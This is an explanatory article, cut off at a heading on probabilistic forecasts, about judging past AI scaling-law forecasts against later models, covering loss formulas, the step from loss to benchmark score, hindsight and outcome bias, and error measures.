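# Judging past scaling-law forecasts against later AI models

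## What does a scaling-law forecast predict?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models (a scaling ladder) by the same recipe, measure how well each one performs, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a model larger than any they have trained. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, goes back to 2001, when Banko and Brill found that error on a word-choice task fell as a power law in the amount of training text. Since 2020, researchers have fitted such curves to large language models and used them to forecast the performance of models that did not yet exist. Many of those models have since been built, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the results.

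Comparing forecasts with later models matters because people use scaling curves to decide how to spend money and plan for safety. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, says that loss forecasts guide decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and shows that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when a forecast goes beyond the range of the fitted models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two mistakes policymakers can make: underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly, and overreacting to technical advances that may never lead to practical applications. To avoid both, they need to know how earlier forecasts turned out.

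### Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model's size, $N$, is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Training compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

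Training compute ($C$) depends on the number of parameters ($N$) and the number of training tokens ($D$). For each token, every parameter requires about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. This gives the approximation $C \approx 6ND$. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked it against a detailed count in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found it close enough. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP).

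The loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, which is text it did not see in training. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one in ten the loss would be 2.30.

Most people outside AI laboratories care about a model's benchmark scores rather than its loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Two common ones in this literature are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems.

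### The formula

The standard law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes, because even a perfect predictor would often be unsure of the next word. According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), under plausible assumptions $E$ estimates the entropy of the data, a measure of that uncertainty. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for using a finite number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these penalties shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, and $A$ and $B$ set their size.

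Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all five constants to more than 400 models and obtained $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Their best-known comparison is between Chinchilla and an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Chinchilla used about the same compute on a model a quarter the size and more than four times the text, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. In the formula, most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from too little data. When the team trained Chinchilla, it beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU and also did better on other tests.

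If developers always split their compute well between size and data, $N$ and $D$ can drop out:

$$L(C) = E + K \cdot C^{-a}$$

This compute-only form gives the lowest loss reachable at each level of compute. $K$ sets the size of the reducible loss, and $a$ sets how fast it falls as compute grows. The exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues imply an $a$ of about 0.15, since the best split of compute between model size and data gives $a = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. OpenAI used a formula of this form for GPT-4. The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, had no $E$ in its compute law, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended a different split between size and data than the one used for Chinchilla.

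Made-up numbers show what the formula does. Take $E = 1.7$, $K = 1000$ and $a = 0.15$.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0.18 | 1.88 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.15}$, or 0.71. The total loss falls by about 7%, then 5%, then 4% with successive increases. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) states that halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/a}$ times as much compute, which here is about a hundredfold increase. The table therefore supports both the optimist's expectation that every further tenfold increase will help and the pessimist's expectation that each will help less than the last.

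A scaling law is specific to the recipe used to train the models it was fitted to. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) fitted the standard formula to many model families and found that all five constants differed dramatically between families. Zhao and Ren show that a forecast also becomes less certain the further it extends from the fitted models, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can extrapolate accurately.

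### Four links from scale to ability

The claim that "scale will go on improving AI until 2030" needs a good deal more than the formula. It is a chain of four predictions:

1. Inputs: how fast compute and data will grow.
2. Loss: what loss those inputs will buy.
3. Score: what benchmark score that loss will buy.
4. Ability: what the score implies about work outside the test.

The scaling law proper covers only the loss link.

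According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year and training datasets 2.5-fold. The report projects that the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 if the trend continues, but it also cites forecasts that compute could grow 125-fold by then without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Fivefold annual growth produces the larger figure in about five years and the smaller in three. Under the made-up law above, 125-fold growth leaves 48% of the reducible loss and 3,000-fold growth leaves 30%, and the difference comes entirely from the input. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less compute, by an estimated factor of two to six each year. Forecasters often account for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied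 by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year.

The step from loss to score usually goes through an S-shaped curve. Written with slightly different letters from those in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), it is

$$\text{score} = c + s \cdot \sigma\big(b\,(L - l_0)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1, $c$ is the score from guessing, $s$ is the distance from there to the top, $l_0$ is the loss at the halfway point and $b$ is the steepness (a negative number, since scores rise as loss falls). Suppose a four-choice test has $c = 25\%$, $s = 75$ points, $l_0 = 1.95$ and $b = -25$. The four models in the table would then score 25%, 30%, 62% and 89%. The first tenfold rise in compute brought the largest drop in loss and hardly moved the score; the next brought a smaller drop in loss and 32 points.

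Real models show the same flat start. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes a suite of openly released models, reports that accuracy stays near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOP even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. In the steep middle of the curve, small errors in loss cause large errors in score. If the made-up model at $10^{24}$ FLOP had a loss 0.04 (2%) above forecast, its score would be 45% instead of 62%.

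*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this method assumes average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and that the S-curve is the right shape. The first assumption looks especially weak, since a model could lower its average loss by getting better at sports reports and no better at algebra. Some forecasters leave loss out. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues fit benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, which replaces the two steps from budget to loss and from loss to score with one.

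The link between benchmark scores and real-world ability has the least theory behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this relationship poorly understood and warns that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. One reason is contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions and can recite the answers. Another is that tests run in tidier conditions than real projects. In one study the report describes, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

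A scaling-law forecast can be right about a model's loss and wrong about its task scores, and GPT-4 is close to an example. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of its own code from models trained with thousands of times less compute, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also forecast performance well on most of the HumanEval problems it tried, though GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group. But on Hindsight Neglect, a task of judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending that trend would have given a badly wrong forecast of GPT-4's score, even though the loss forecast was accurate.

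Errors in a forecast can also cancel out. If a forecaster expects compute to grow a hundredfold with no change in algorithms, but it grows only tenfold while better algorithms make each operation as effective as ten were before, the predicted score comes true even though both assumptions were wrong. Saying that a scaling forecast failed or came true is therefore incomplete without saying which part of the forecast was right or wrong.

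### Backtests, preregistered forecasts and retrospective evaluations

In a backtest, the analyst fits the method only to older or smaller models and scores its predictions on later or larger ones that already exist. Choshen and colleagues ran backtests using data on 485 published models. For each model family, they fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and compared its predicted loss for the largest ones with the recorded loss. At best, their predictions were typically off by about 4%. Simple baselines that assumed the large model would do no better than the small ones were off by 18% on average.

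Backtests are easy to run, and an analyst can repeat them across dozens of model families, but the results already exist when the analyst chooses the method. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues report that a larger value of one constant in their fitting procedure gave poor predictions of held-out larger runs. Anyone who chooses the constant for that reason is using some information from the held-out runs to make the forecast. A backtest of this design also stays within one model family, so it cannot show what happens when developers change the training recipe.

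A preregistered forecast avoids the leak because the forecaster publishes it, with its scoring rule, before anyone knows the outcome. Marin reports one for the largest Delphi model, which was trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training finished, but its report cites no public record of them from that time, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the timing.

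Retrospective evaluation means scoring a forecast after its outcome is known. Preregistration fixes the scoring rule in advance, but when a forecast came without one, the scorer has to choose the benchmark, the date and the size of an acceptable miss already knowing the result. Sometimes the prediction itself is hard to reconstruct. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, of which only 19 came with analysis code and only 17 with the scores or model checkpoints behind the fit.

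The wording of the forecast matters as much as the type of test. The scaling law $L(C)$ predicts loss from compute and doesn't include a date. "A model trained by this recipe with $10^{25}$ FLOP will have a loss of 1.88" is a conditional forecast, which remains untested if nobody trains such a model. "The best model of 2028 will have a loss of 1.88" is a calendar forecast, which can fail because a data centre is delayed, even if the scaling law holds. Some calendar forecasts don't mention compute at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that by 2030 AI systems will complete software tasks that take engineers several days, if progress continues at its current rate. This projection extends a trend over time.

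Judging a conditional forecast requires knowing whether its condition was met, which developers often don't disclose. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, and it plotted its loss forecast against compute scaled so that GPT-4's equals 1. Readers can see that the curve passed through GPT-4's point, but they would have to guess its training compute $C$ to apply anyone else's scaling law to it.

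## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgment, and what prevents it?

Anyone who scores a 2020 forecast today already knows how GPT-3 and GPT-4 turned out. That knowledge can make the results seem more predictable than they were, an effect called hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome can also influence how the scorer interprets an ambiguous sentence in the forecast. The classic experiments on hindsight bias concern wars, diplomacy and clinical cases, so applying them to AI forecasts takes some inference.

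### Experiments on hindsight bias

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, asked students in Israel to read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know. One account described the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. It had four possible endings. One group of students read only the account. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence presenting one of the endings as what had really happened, so three of those four groups read something false. Everybody then estimated the probability of all four endings in the light of the account. These are the averages, with about 20 students in each group:

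| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. Telling students an ending raised the probability they gave it in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds tended to rise most for the endings that had seemed least likely. The stated ending also affected which facts students thought mattered. One sentence in the Gurkha account says that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who thought the Gurkhas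 had won.

Fischhoff then tested whether people could set the outcome aside. Eighty students read the accounts with an ending attached and were told to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had read no ending. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 10.8. Someone who grades a forecast about GPT-3 and promises to disregard how GPT-3 turned out is in much the same position as those eighty students.

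It can be reasonable to change one's mind after learning an outcome. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, a fifth draw comes up blue. That is a reason to raise the estimated chance of blue on the next draw, but not to claim that blue had looked more likely than red before the fifth. Similarly, GPT-3's success was a good reason to expect more from the next large model, but it doesn't show how much anyone should have expected from GPT-3.

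The same report describes how people can misremember their own forecasts once they believe they know the outcome. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the USSR in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Fischhoff and Beyth later unexpectedly asked them to recall those numbers and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. Two weeks later, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. Memory was less biased for events that students thought had not happened. Only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, compared with about half expected by chance.

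Misremembering their forecasts made the past look less surprising to the students. Of the events they had originally given no chance, 10% happened, as far as they knew. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, hardly any had happened. A forecaster who misremembers in this way has little reason to change method.

### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If judgments follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to roughly 0.35 standard deviations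 when the groups are of equal size. The two estimates are similar, although the earlier review calls the effect small. Both reviews found larger effects with almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. The 2004 review found smaller effects with real events and case histories, which scaling forecasts resemble.

Replications of the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60. One failure, by Seda and colleagues (2025), is a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*. It repeated the test of ignoring a known outcome with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12 across all its comparisons. The other failure has a nearly identical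 abstract and may describe the same data. The reviews still give good reason to believe the effect is real, but subtracting a fixed 10.8 points would not reliably correct a grader's judgment.

Chen and colleagues also tested how knowing a result affects expectations about the future. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that this second study, with 608 participants, replicated a 1977 experiment and found an effect of 0.40. In the scaling debate, the corresponding error would be to overestimate how strongly one successful extrapolation supports the next.

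Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels, though they say the evidence for separating them is still sparse:

- Memory distortion: "I said it would happen." A researcher remembers having predicted GPT-3's abilities when an old email shows only mild interest.
- Inevitability: "It had to happen." The researcher remembers the email correctly but now thinks the smooth loss curve left no other possibility.
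- Foreseeability: "I knew it would happen." The researcher also believes that he personally saw it coming.

An old email can correct the researcher's memory, but it does much less to reduce the feeling that the outcome was inevitable. According to Roese and Vohs, that feeling comes mainly from having a coherent explanation, and a better explanation makes the bias stronger. A surprising result can also increase it if people then find an explanation that removes the surprise. This happens unusually easily with scaling laws because, in retrospect, a straight line drawn through the small models and extended to the large one looks like the only line anyone could have drawn.

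### Good luck and good forecasts

A scorer can remember the odds correctly and still judge a forecaster unfairly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, along with the probabilities that the decision maker had. In one, a physician goes ahead with heart surgery that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so a changed view of the odds can't account for the gap. Baron and Hershey use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the quality of the thinking.

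Outcome bias has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found effects between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64.

A sound forecasting method that gives events a 90% chance will still miss one time in ten, and a poor method will sometimes hit. The forecaster in the earlier example, who overestimated compute growth and underestimated algorithmic progress, got the score right because the two errors offset each other. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is still fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If a laboratory publishes a forecast without its data or method, outsiders have little besides the result to judge it by. A long series of results is also far more informative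 than a single one.

Even a scorer who has neither bias can be misled if people remember only the forecasters who were right. Suppose 64 people answer six yes-or-no questions about future models by tossing a coin. On average, one of them gets all six right. If journalists interview that person and nobody looks up the other 63, readers see only a perfect record. That record is accurate, so correcting the winner's memory wouldn't help. The scorer has to choose which forecasters to include by a rule that doesn't depend on who was right, such as including everyone who answered a particular survey or published on the question in a given year.

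Forecasters who were wrong also find ways to defend their record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts over some two decades, described these defences in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts said that the forecast's conditions had never been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Some said that politics is too unpredictable for the miss to count, or that they had made the right mistake. Experts whose forecasts had failed used these defences more readily than those whose forecasts had come true.

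Each of these defences can be true. For example, a conditional forecast is untested if its condition wasn't met. But Tetlock's finding gives a scorer reason to check whether the excuse was in the original text and whether the forecaster applies the same standard to successes. If a shock can excuse a miss, a hit that depended on a lucky shock shouldn't count either. Roese and Vohs describe a related pattern: people who felt in control of a failure tend to say that nobody could have predicted it, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. Forecasters whose predictions failed will probably say the first, and commentators the second.

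### The same errors in the scaling debate

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and early advocate of scaling, describes how GPT-3's success came to seem obvious in hindsight. By his account, most people found the GPT-3 paper disappointing when it appeared in May 2020, because a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 had made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, he writes, researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along".

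Gwern's remark is an anecdote that points to one post calling the paper disappointing but names no researcher who later claimed foresight. He was also on the side that won, and hindsight may have distorted his own memory of how others reacted two years earlier. Some researchers may have been justified in claiming foresight. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in January 2020, so anyone who endorsed them then could say they had expected a larger model to have a lower loss. Expecting GPT-3 to perform new tasks from a few examples in its prompt was a different prediction, which did not follow from those laws. Only a dated text can show which of the two a researcher expected.

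Gwern's essay also contains forecasts for the following two years, with his later comments in brackets, and they show how much the wording matters. He predicted that PaLM, a Google model, would have the highest parameter count of any dense Transformer (one that uses all its parameters for every token). A single larger dense Transformer would refute this. He also predicted that there would probably be at least one unexpected shift, in which "something will emerge solving something intractable", and he later counted the launch of ChatGPT as that shift. This is a generous reading of a vague forecast, because elsewhere on the page he describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, which is hard to call a solution to something intractable.

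ChatGPT also appears beside a failed forecast, in which Gwern expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. He calls this his most important wrong prediction, then says he doesn't feel bad about it because such moments are impossible to predict. The same event therefore serves as a hit for one forecast and an excuse for another. To his credit, readers can notice this problem because he left the original wording in place, marked the miss prominently and mentioned a third party's evaluation.

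The essay also says that "the curves have not bent", without saying which curves, so an analyst can choose the axes after seeing the results. For the four made-up models in the previous section, loss flattens when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If the analyst subtracts the irreducible loss and puts both axes on logarithmic scales, the same models lie on a straight line. Both graphs are accurate, so a critic can publish the first and an enthusiast the second. Checking whether later models are "on trend" tests a forecast only if the forecaster named the quantity and the scale beforehand.

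### Reconstructing an old forecast

Much of this can be avoided by doing the work in a fixed order, with the results last.

1. Find the original text and its date. Quotations in later articles won't do, and neither will the author's recollection. If the page has changed since, use an archived copy, and keep later comments apart from the forecast.
2. Write down the quantity, the target date, the conditions and the stated uncertainty, each next to the words that support it. Where the text gives none, write "not stated". It is tempting to fill the gap with whatever the forecaster must have meant, and that is where knowledge of the outcome gets in.
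3. List every reasonable reading. It helps to ask someone who dislikes the forecaster's general view, and someone who shares it, to add to the list.
4. Choose a scoring rule for each reading, including the benchmark, the size of an acceptable miss and what will count as untested.
5. Look at the results, and apply the rules as written. If a rule turns out to be unworkable, change it openly and give the verdict under both versions.

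A forecast published in 2020 might have read "scaling will keep improving language models". That sentence leaves out which quantity will improve, by what date, under what conditions and with what probability. "Scaling" could mean more parameters, data or compute, and "keep improving" could mean any improvement at all or improvement that doesn't slow down. The table shows how three readings score against the four made-up models from the previous section, which range from $10^{22}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP and get 25%, 30%, 62% and 89% on a four-choice test.

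| Reading | Scoring rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute will lower the loss | Loss falls with every tenfold increase up to $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2.20, 2.05, 1.95, 1.88 | Correct |
| More compute will bring steady, substantial gains on tests | Every tenfold increase up to $10^{25}$ FLOP adds at least 10 points | Gains of 5, 32 and 27 points | Wrong |
| Test scores will go on rising beyond $10^{25}$ FLOP | A model with $10^{26}$ FLOP scores above 89% | No such model exists | Untested |

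Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the sentence came true. The second verdict also depends on the threshold. It would be "correct" at four points instead of ten, and a scorer who had already seen the gain of 5 could pick the threshold that gave the verdict they wanted. Readings other than these three are also possible. Someone might take the sentence to mean that larger training runs, not better algorithms, will account for most of the progress.

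A scorer should publish all the verdicts and not average them. The forecaster also shouldn't get much credit for the reading that proved correct, that more compute would lower the loss a little. Most people who in 2020 expected a slowdown could have accepted that too, so it doesn't favour the optimists over them. An author should get credit for the stronger claim only if the text made it.

The problem with the last step is that anyone scoring forecasts about GPT-3 now already knows it was a success. The order still helps with details the scorer hasn't looked up, such as the exact score on a particular benchmark, but another safeguard is needed for outcomes the scorer already knows.

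### How well the remedies work

The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about one technique, considering the opposite, in which the judge explains how an outcome that didn't happen could have happened. In an experiment they describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each of the competing diagnoses might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Roese and Vohs call the strategy consistently effective, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis may have hidden the effect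 of a useful intervention by combining many kinds, or their narrative review may give too much weight to the successes. The technique takes little enough effort to be worth using anyway.

Roese and Vohs recommend thinking of only two or three ways things could have gone differently, because trying to think of more can increase the bias. In several experiments they review, people who had to think of two alternatives showed less bias, whereas people who had to think of ten showed more, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Before scoring a forecast about GPT-3, a grader could write down that the loss might have fallen as predicted with no useful gain on tasks, or that the gains might have been too small to justify the cost. According to Gwern, many readers of the GPT-3 paper at first thought the gains were too small to justify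 the cost.

Blind grading hides the outcome from the person who interprets the forecasts. That person lists the possible readings and sets the scoring rules, a second person collects the results without seeing the forecasts, and a third scores the forecasts against the results. Fischhoff's experiments support keeping graders unaware of the results, because people in them could not reliably ignore an outcome after learning it. But the experiments didn't test blind grading itself, so they don't show how much accuracy the extra work would add.

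It is hard to find qualified graders who don't know how a famous model performed. People outside the field may not know how GPT-3 did on a benchmark, but they may also be unable to judge whether a reading of the forecast is reasonable. For less familiar results, researchers could adapt Fischhoff's design as a partial check. They would give several graders the same forecast with different invented outcomes, compare the graders' readings, and tell them afterwards about the deception. If graders who think the model did well find a bolder claim in the text than graders who think it did badly, the text is too vague to support a single verdict.

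A language model is a flawed substitute for a judge who doesn't know the outcome if its training data include later articles about GPT-3. Instructing it to consider only what people knew in 2020 doesn't remove that information, so its reading of an ambiguous sentence may reflect what later writers said the sentence meant. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) discusses the same problem in tests of language models on questions whose answers already exist. Later information can leak in through the training data, and also through search tools, because filtering web pages by date is unreliable.

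Using a judge model whose training data end before the outcome would help, if the developer's stated cut-off is accurate and later training added no newer text. For GPT-3, that means a model trained only on text from before May 2020. The models from that time are GPT-3 itself and weaker ones, which would judge a subtle forecast poorly, so someone would have to train a better one on old text. If a model gives a correct, detailed answer when asked about the outcome, that suggests leakage, but a wrong answer doesn't rule leakage out.

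Preregistration limits the scorer's freedom the most. Marin used it for the largest Delphi model, and some researchers have used it for benchmark scores. Once a forecast's wording is public, the forecaster can't quietly raise a remembered probability or switch to a more favorable benchmark. But the record only helps if people consult it. The students in the Nixon study had written down their forecasts and still misremembered them. Fischhoff and Beyth found much the same bias in students who had made no forecast and only reconstructed one afterwards.

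A preregistered forecast can also be vague. If a group registers twenty forecasts and advertises the three that came true, readers can discover the selection only by reading all twenty in the public record. A preregistered forecast can also come true despite poor reasoning, so outcome bias remains.

Someone scoring old forecasts can still preregister the scoring by publishing the list of forecasts, how each will be interpreted, and the scoring rules before collecting the results. Readers can then see whether the benchmark or the threshold changed once the exact numbers came in. Preregistration can't make a forecast from 2020 more precise, and the scorer may already know roughly what happened.

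## How is the gap between a predicted curve and later results measured?

After deciding what a forecast meant, a scorer must choose how to measure its error. The same result can differ from the forecast by 1% in loss, 6% in reducible loss and a factor of 1.5 in compute.

### Errors in loss and in compute

Most papers on scaling laws report the relative error in loss,

$$\frac{|\hat L - L|}{L}$$

where $\hat L$ is the predicted loss and $L$ the measured one. Choshen and colleagues tried to establish how small this error needs to be. They looked at experiments in which researchers trained two models that differed in one respect, and found no widely adopted change that rested on a difference of less than 4%. Restarting the same training run from different random numbers changed the loss by up to 3.5%. They concluded that about 4% is the best accuracy anyone should expect or require of a scaling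 law.

Careful forecasts can be much more accurate than that. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data trained with up to $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The researchers then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst, so random variation between those runs must have been far below 3.5%.

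A percentage of the total loss can still flatter a forecast, because much of the loss is irreducible. Suppose the law is

$$L = 1.7 + 0.3\,(C/C_0)^{-0.15}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute of some reference run. For a model with compute $C_0$, the law predicts a loss of 2.00. If the measured loss is 2.02, the relative error is 1%. But the reducible loss is 0.32 instead of 0.30, and the error in that part, $|\hat L - L|/(L - E)$, is 6%.

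The horizontal error expresses the same miss in compute. On a graph with compute along the bottom and loss up the side, it is the sideways distance from the result to the curve. Zhao and Ren show how to invert a power law to find the resources that a given loss requires. For this law,

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{0.3}{L-1.7}\right)^{1/0.15}$$

A loss of 2.02 gives $C = 0.65\,C_0$. The law predicted that 65% of the model's compute would be enough to reach this loss, so the model used about 1.5 times the predicted compute.

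The same error in loss corresponds to a larger compute shortfall further along the curve, where the curve is flatter. At $1000\,C_0$ the law predicts a loss of 1.806. If the model's loss were again 0.02 too high, the relative error would still be about 1%, but the compute shortfall would be more than threefold.

A horizontal error can be converted into months if the scorer knows how fast compute is growing. At fivefold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers make up a 1.5-fold shortfall in about three months. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Unlike the error in loss, the figure in months therefore depends on assumptions about how fast compute grows and algorithms improve. The shortfall also depends on the fitted constants, which can differ between fits that match the small models equally well. With an irreducible loss of 1.5 and the same exponent,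 a measured loss of 2.02 against a predicted 2.00 would mean a shortfall of only 1.3-fold.

Researchers also use the horizontal measure to compare scaling laws with each other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated how much compute developers saved by switching from the split between model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues recommended to the one used for Chinchilla. To reach the same loss, the Kaplan split needed 1.75 times as much compute at the scale of GPT-2 and four times as much at the scale of PaLM.

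For quantities that grow exponentially, such as training compute, absolute error penalizes a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low by the same factor. Suppose one forecaster predicts that compute will grow 8-fold, another predicts 32-fold, and it grows 16-fold. Both were wrong by a factor of two, but their absolute errors are 8 and 16, so the low forecast looks twice as good. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, describe this asymmetry in epidemic forecasts and recommend also scoring the logarithms, which treats the two misses alike. When a miss is small, the difference between the logarithms is close to the relative error.

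An average error can hide where a scaling law fails. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to cheaper training runs, then tested them on 112 expensive ones. Over all 112 runs, the paper's own formula had an average error of 0.60%, and the standard formula's was 3.9 times as large. On models with close to the best ratio of data to size, the standard formula's error was 3.47%, the highest of any formula tested. A developer planning an efficient run would care most about those models.

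### Errors in benchmark scores

The simplest error measure for a benchmark is the difference in percentage points. Its drawback is that a point represents different amounts of progress at different places on the S-curve from loss to score. The logit scale corrects for this by stretching both ends:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and a score of 95% has a logit of 2.94.

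Suppose the logit of a benchmark score rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute. A model then does as well as the forecast for a model with about 3.2 times its compute, which is half of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The error is 0.5 on the logit scale whatever the forecast was, but its size in percentage points depends on the forecast. The model scores 62% if the forecast was 50%, a miss of 12 points, and 97% if the forecast was 95%, a miss of 2 points. A shortfall of 0.5 on the logit scale would be 12 points at 50% and 3 points at 95%.

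Averaging forecast errors in percentage points gives the most weight to benchmarks in the middle of their range. Almost any forecasting method will look accurate on a nearly saturated benchmark, so adding easy tests could improve a forecaster's record.

The logit scale exaggerates small differences between scores near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct raises the logit by 0.7, which is more than going from 50 to 62 does. A perfect score has an infinite logit. Near the bottom of a benchmark, the differences may also be due to chance. On a multiple-choice test, the scorer should first subtract the score expected from guessing. With four choices, a raw score of 30% is only 7% of the way from guessing to the maximum. It makes sense to report the error in both percentage points and logits, and to leave extreme scores out of the logit average, using a cut-off chosen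 in advance.

### Forecasts that come with probabilities

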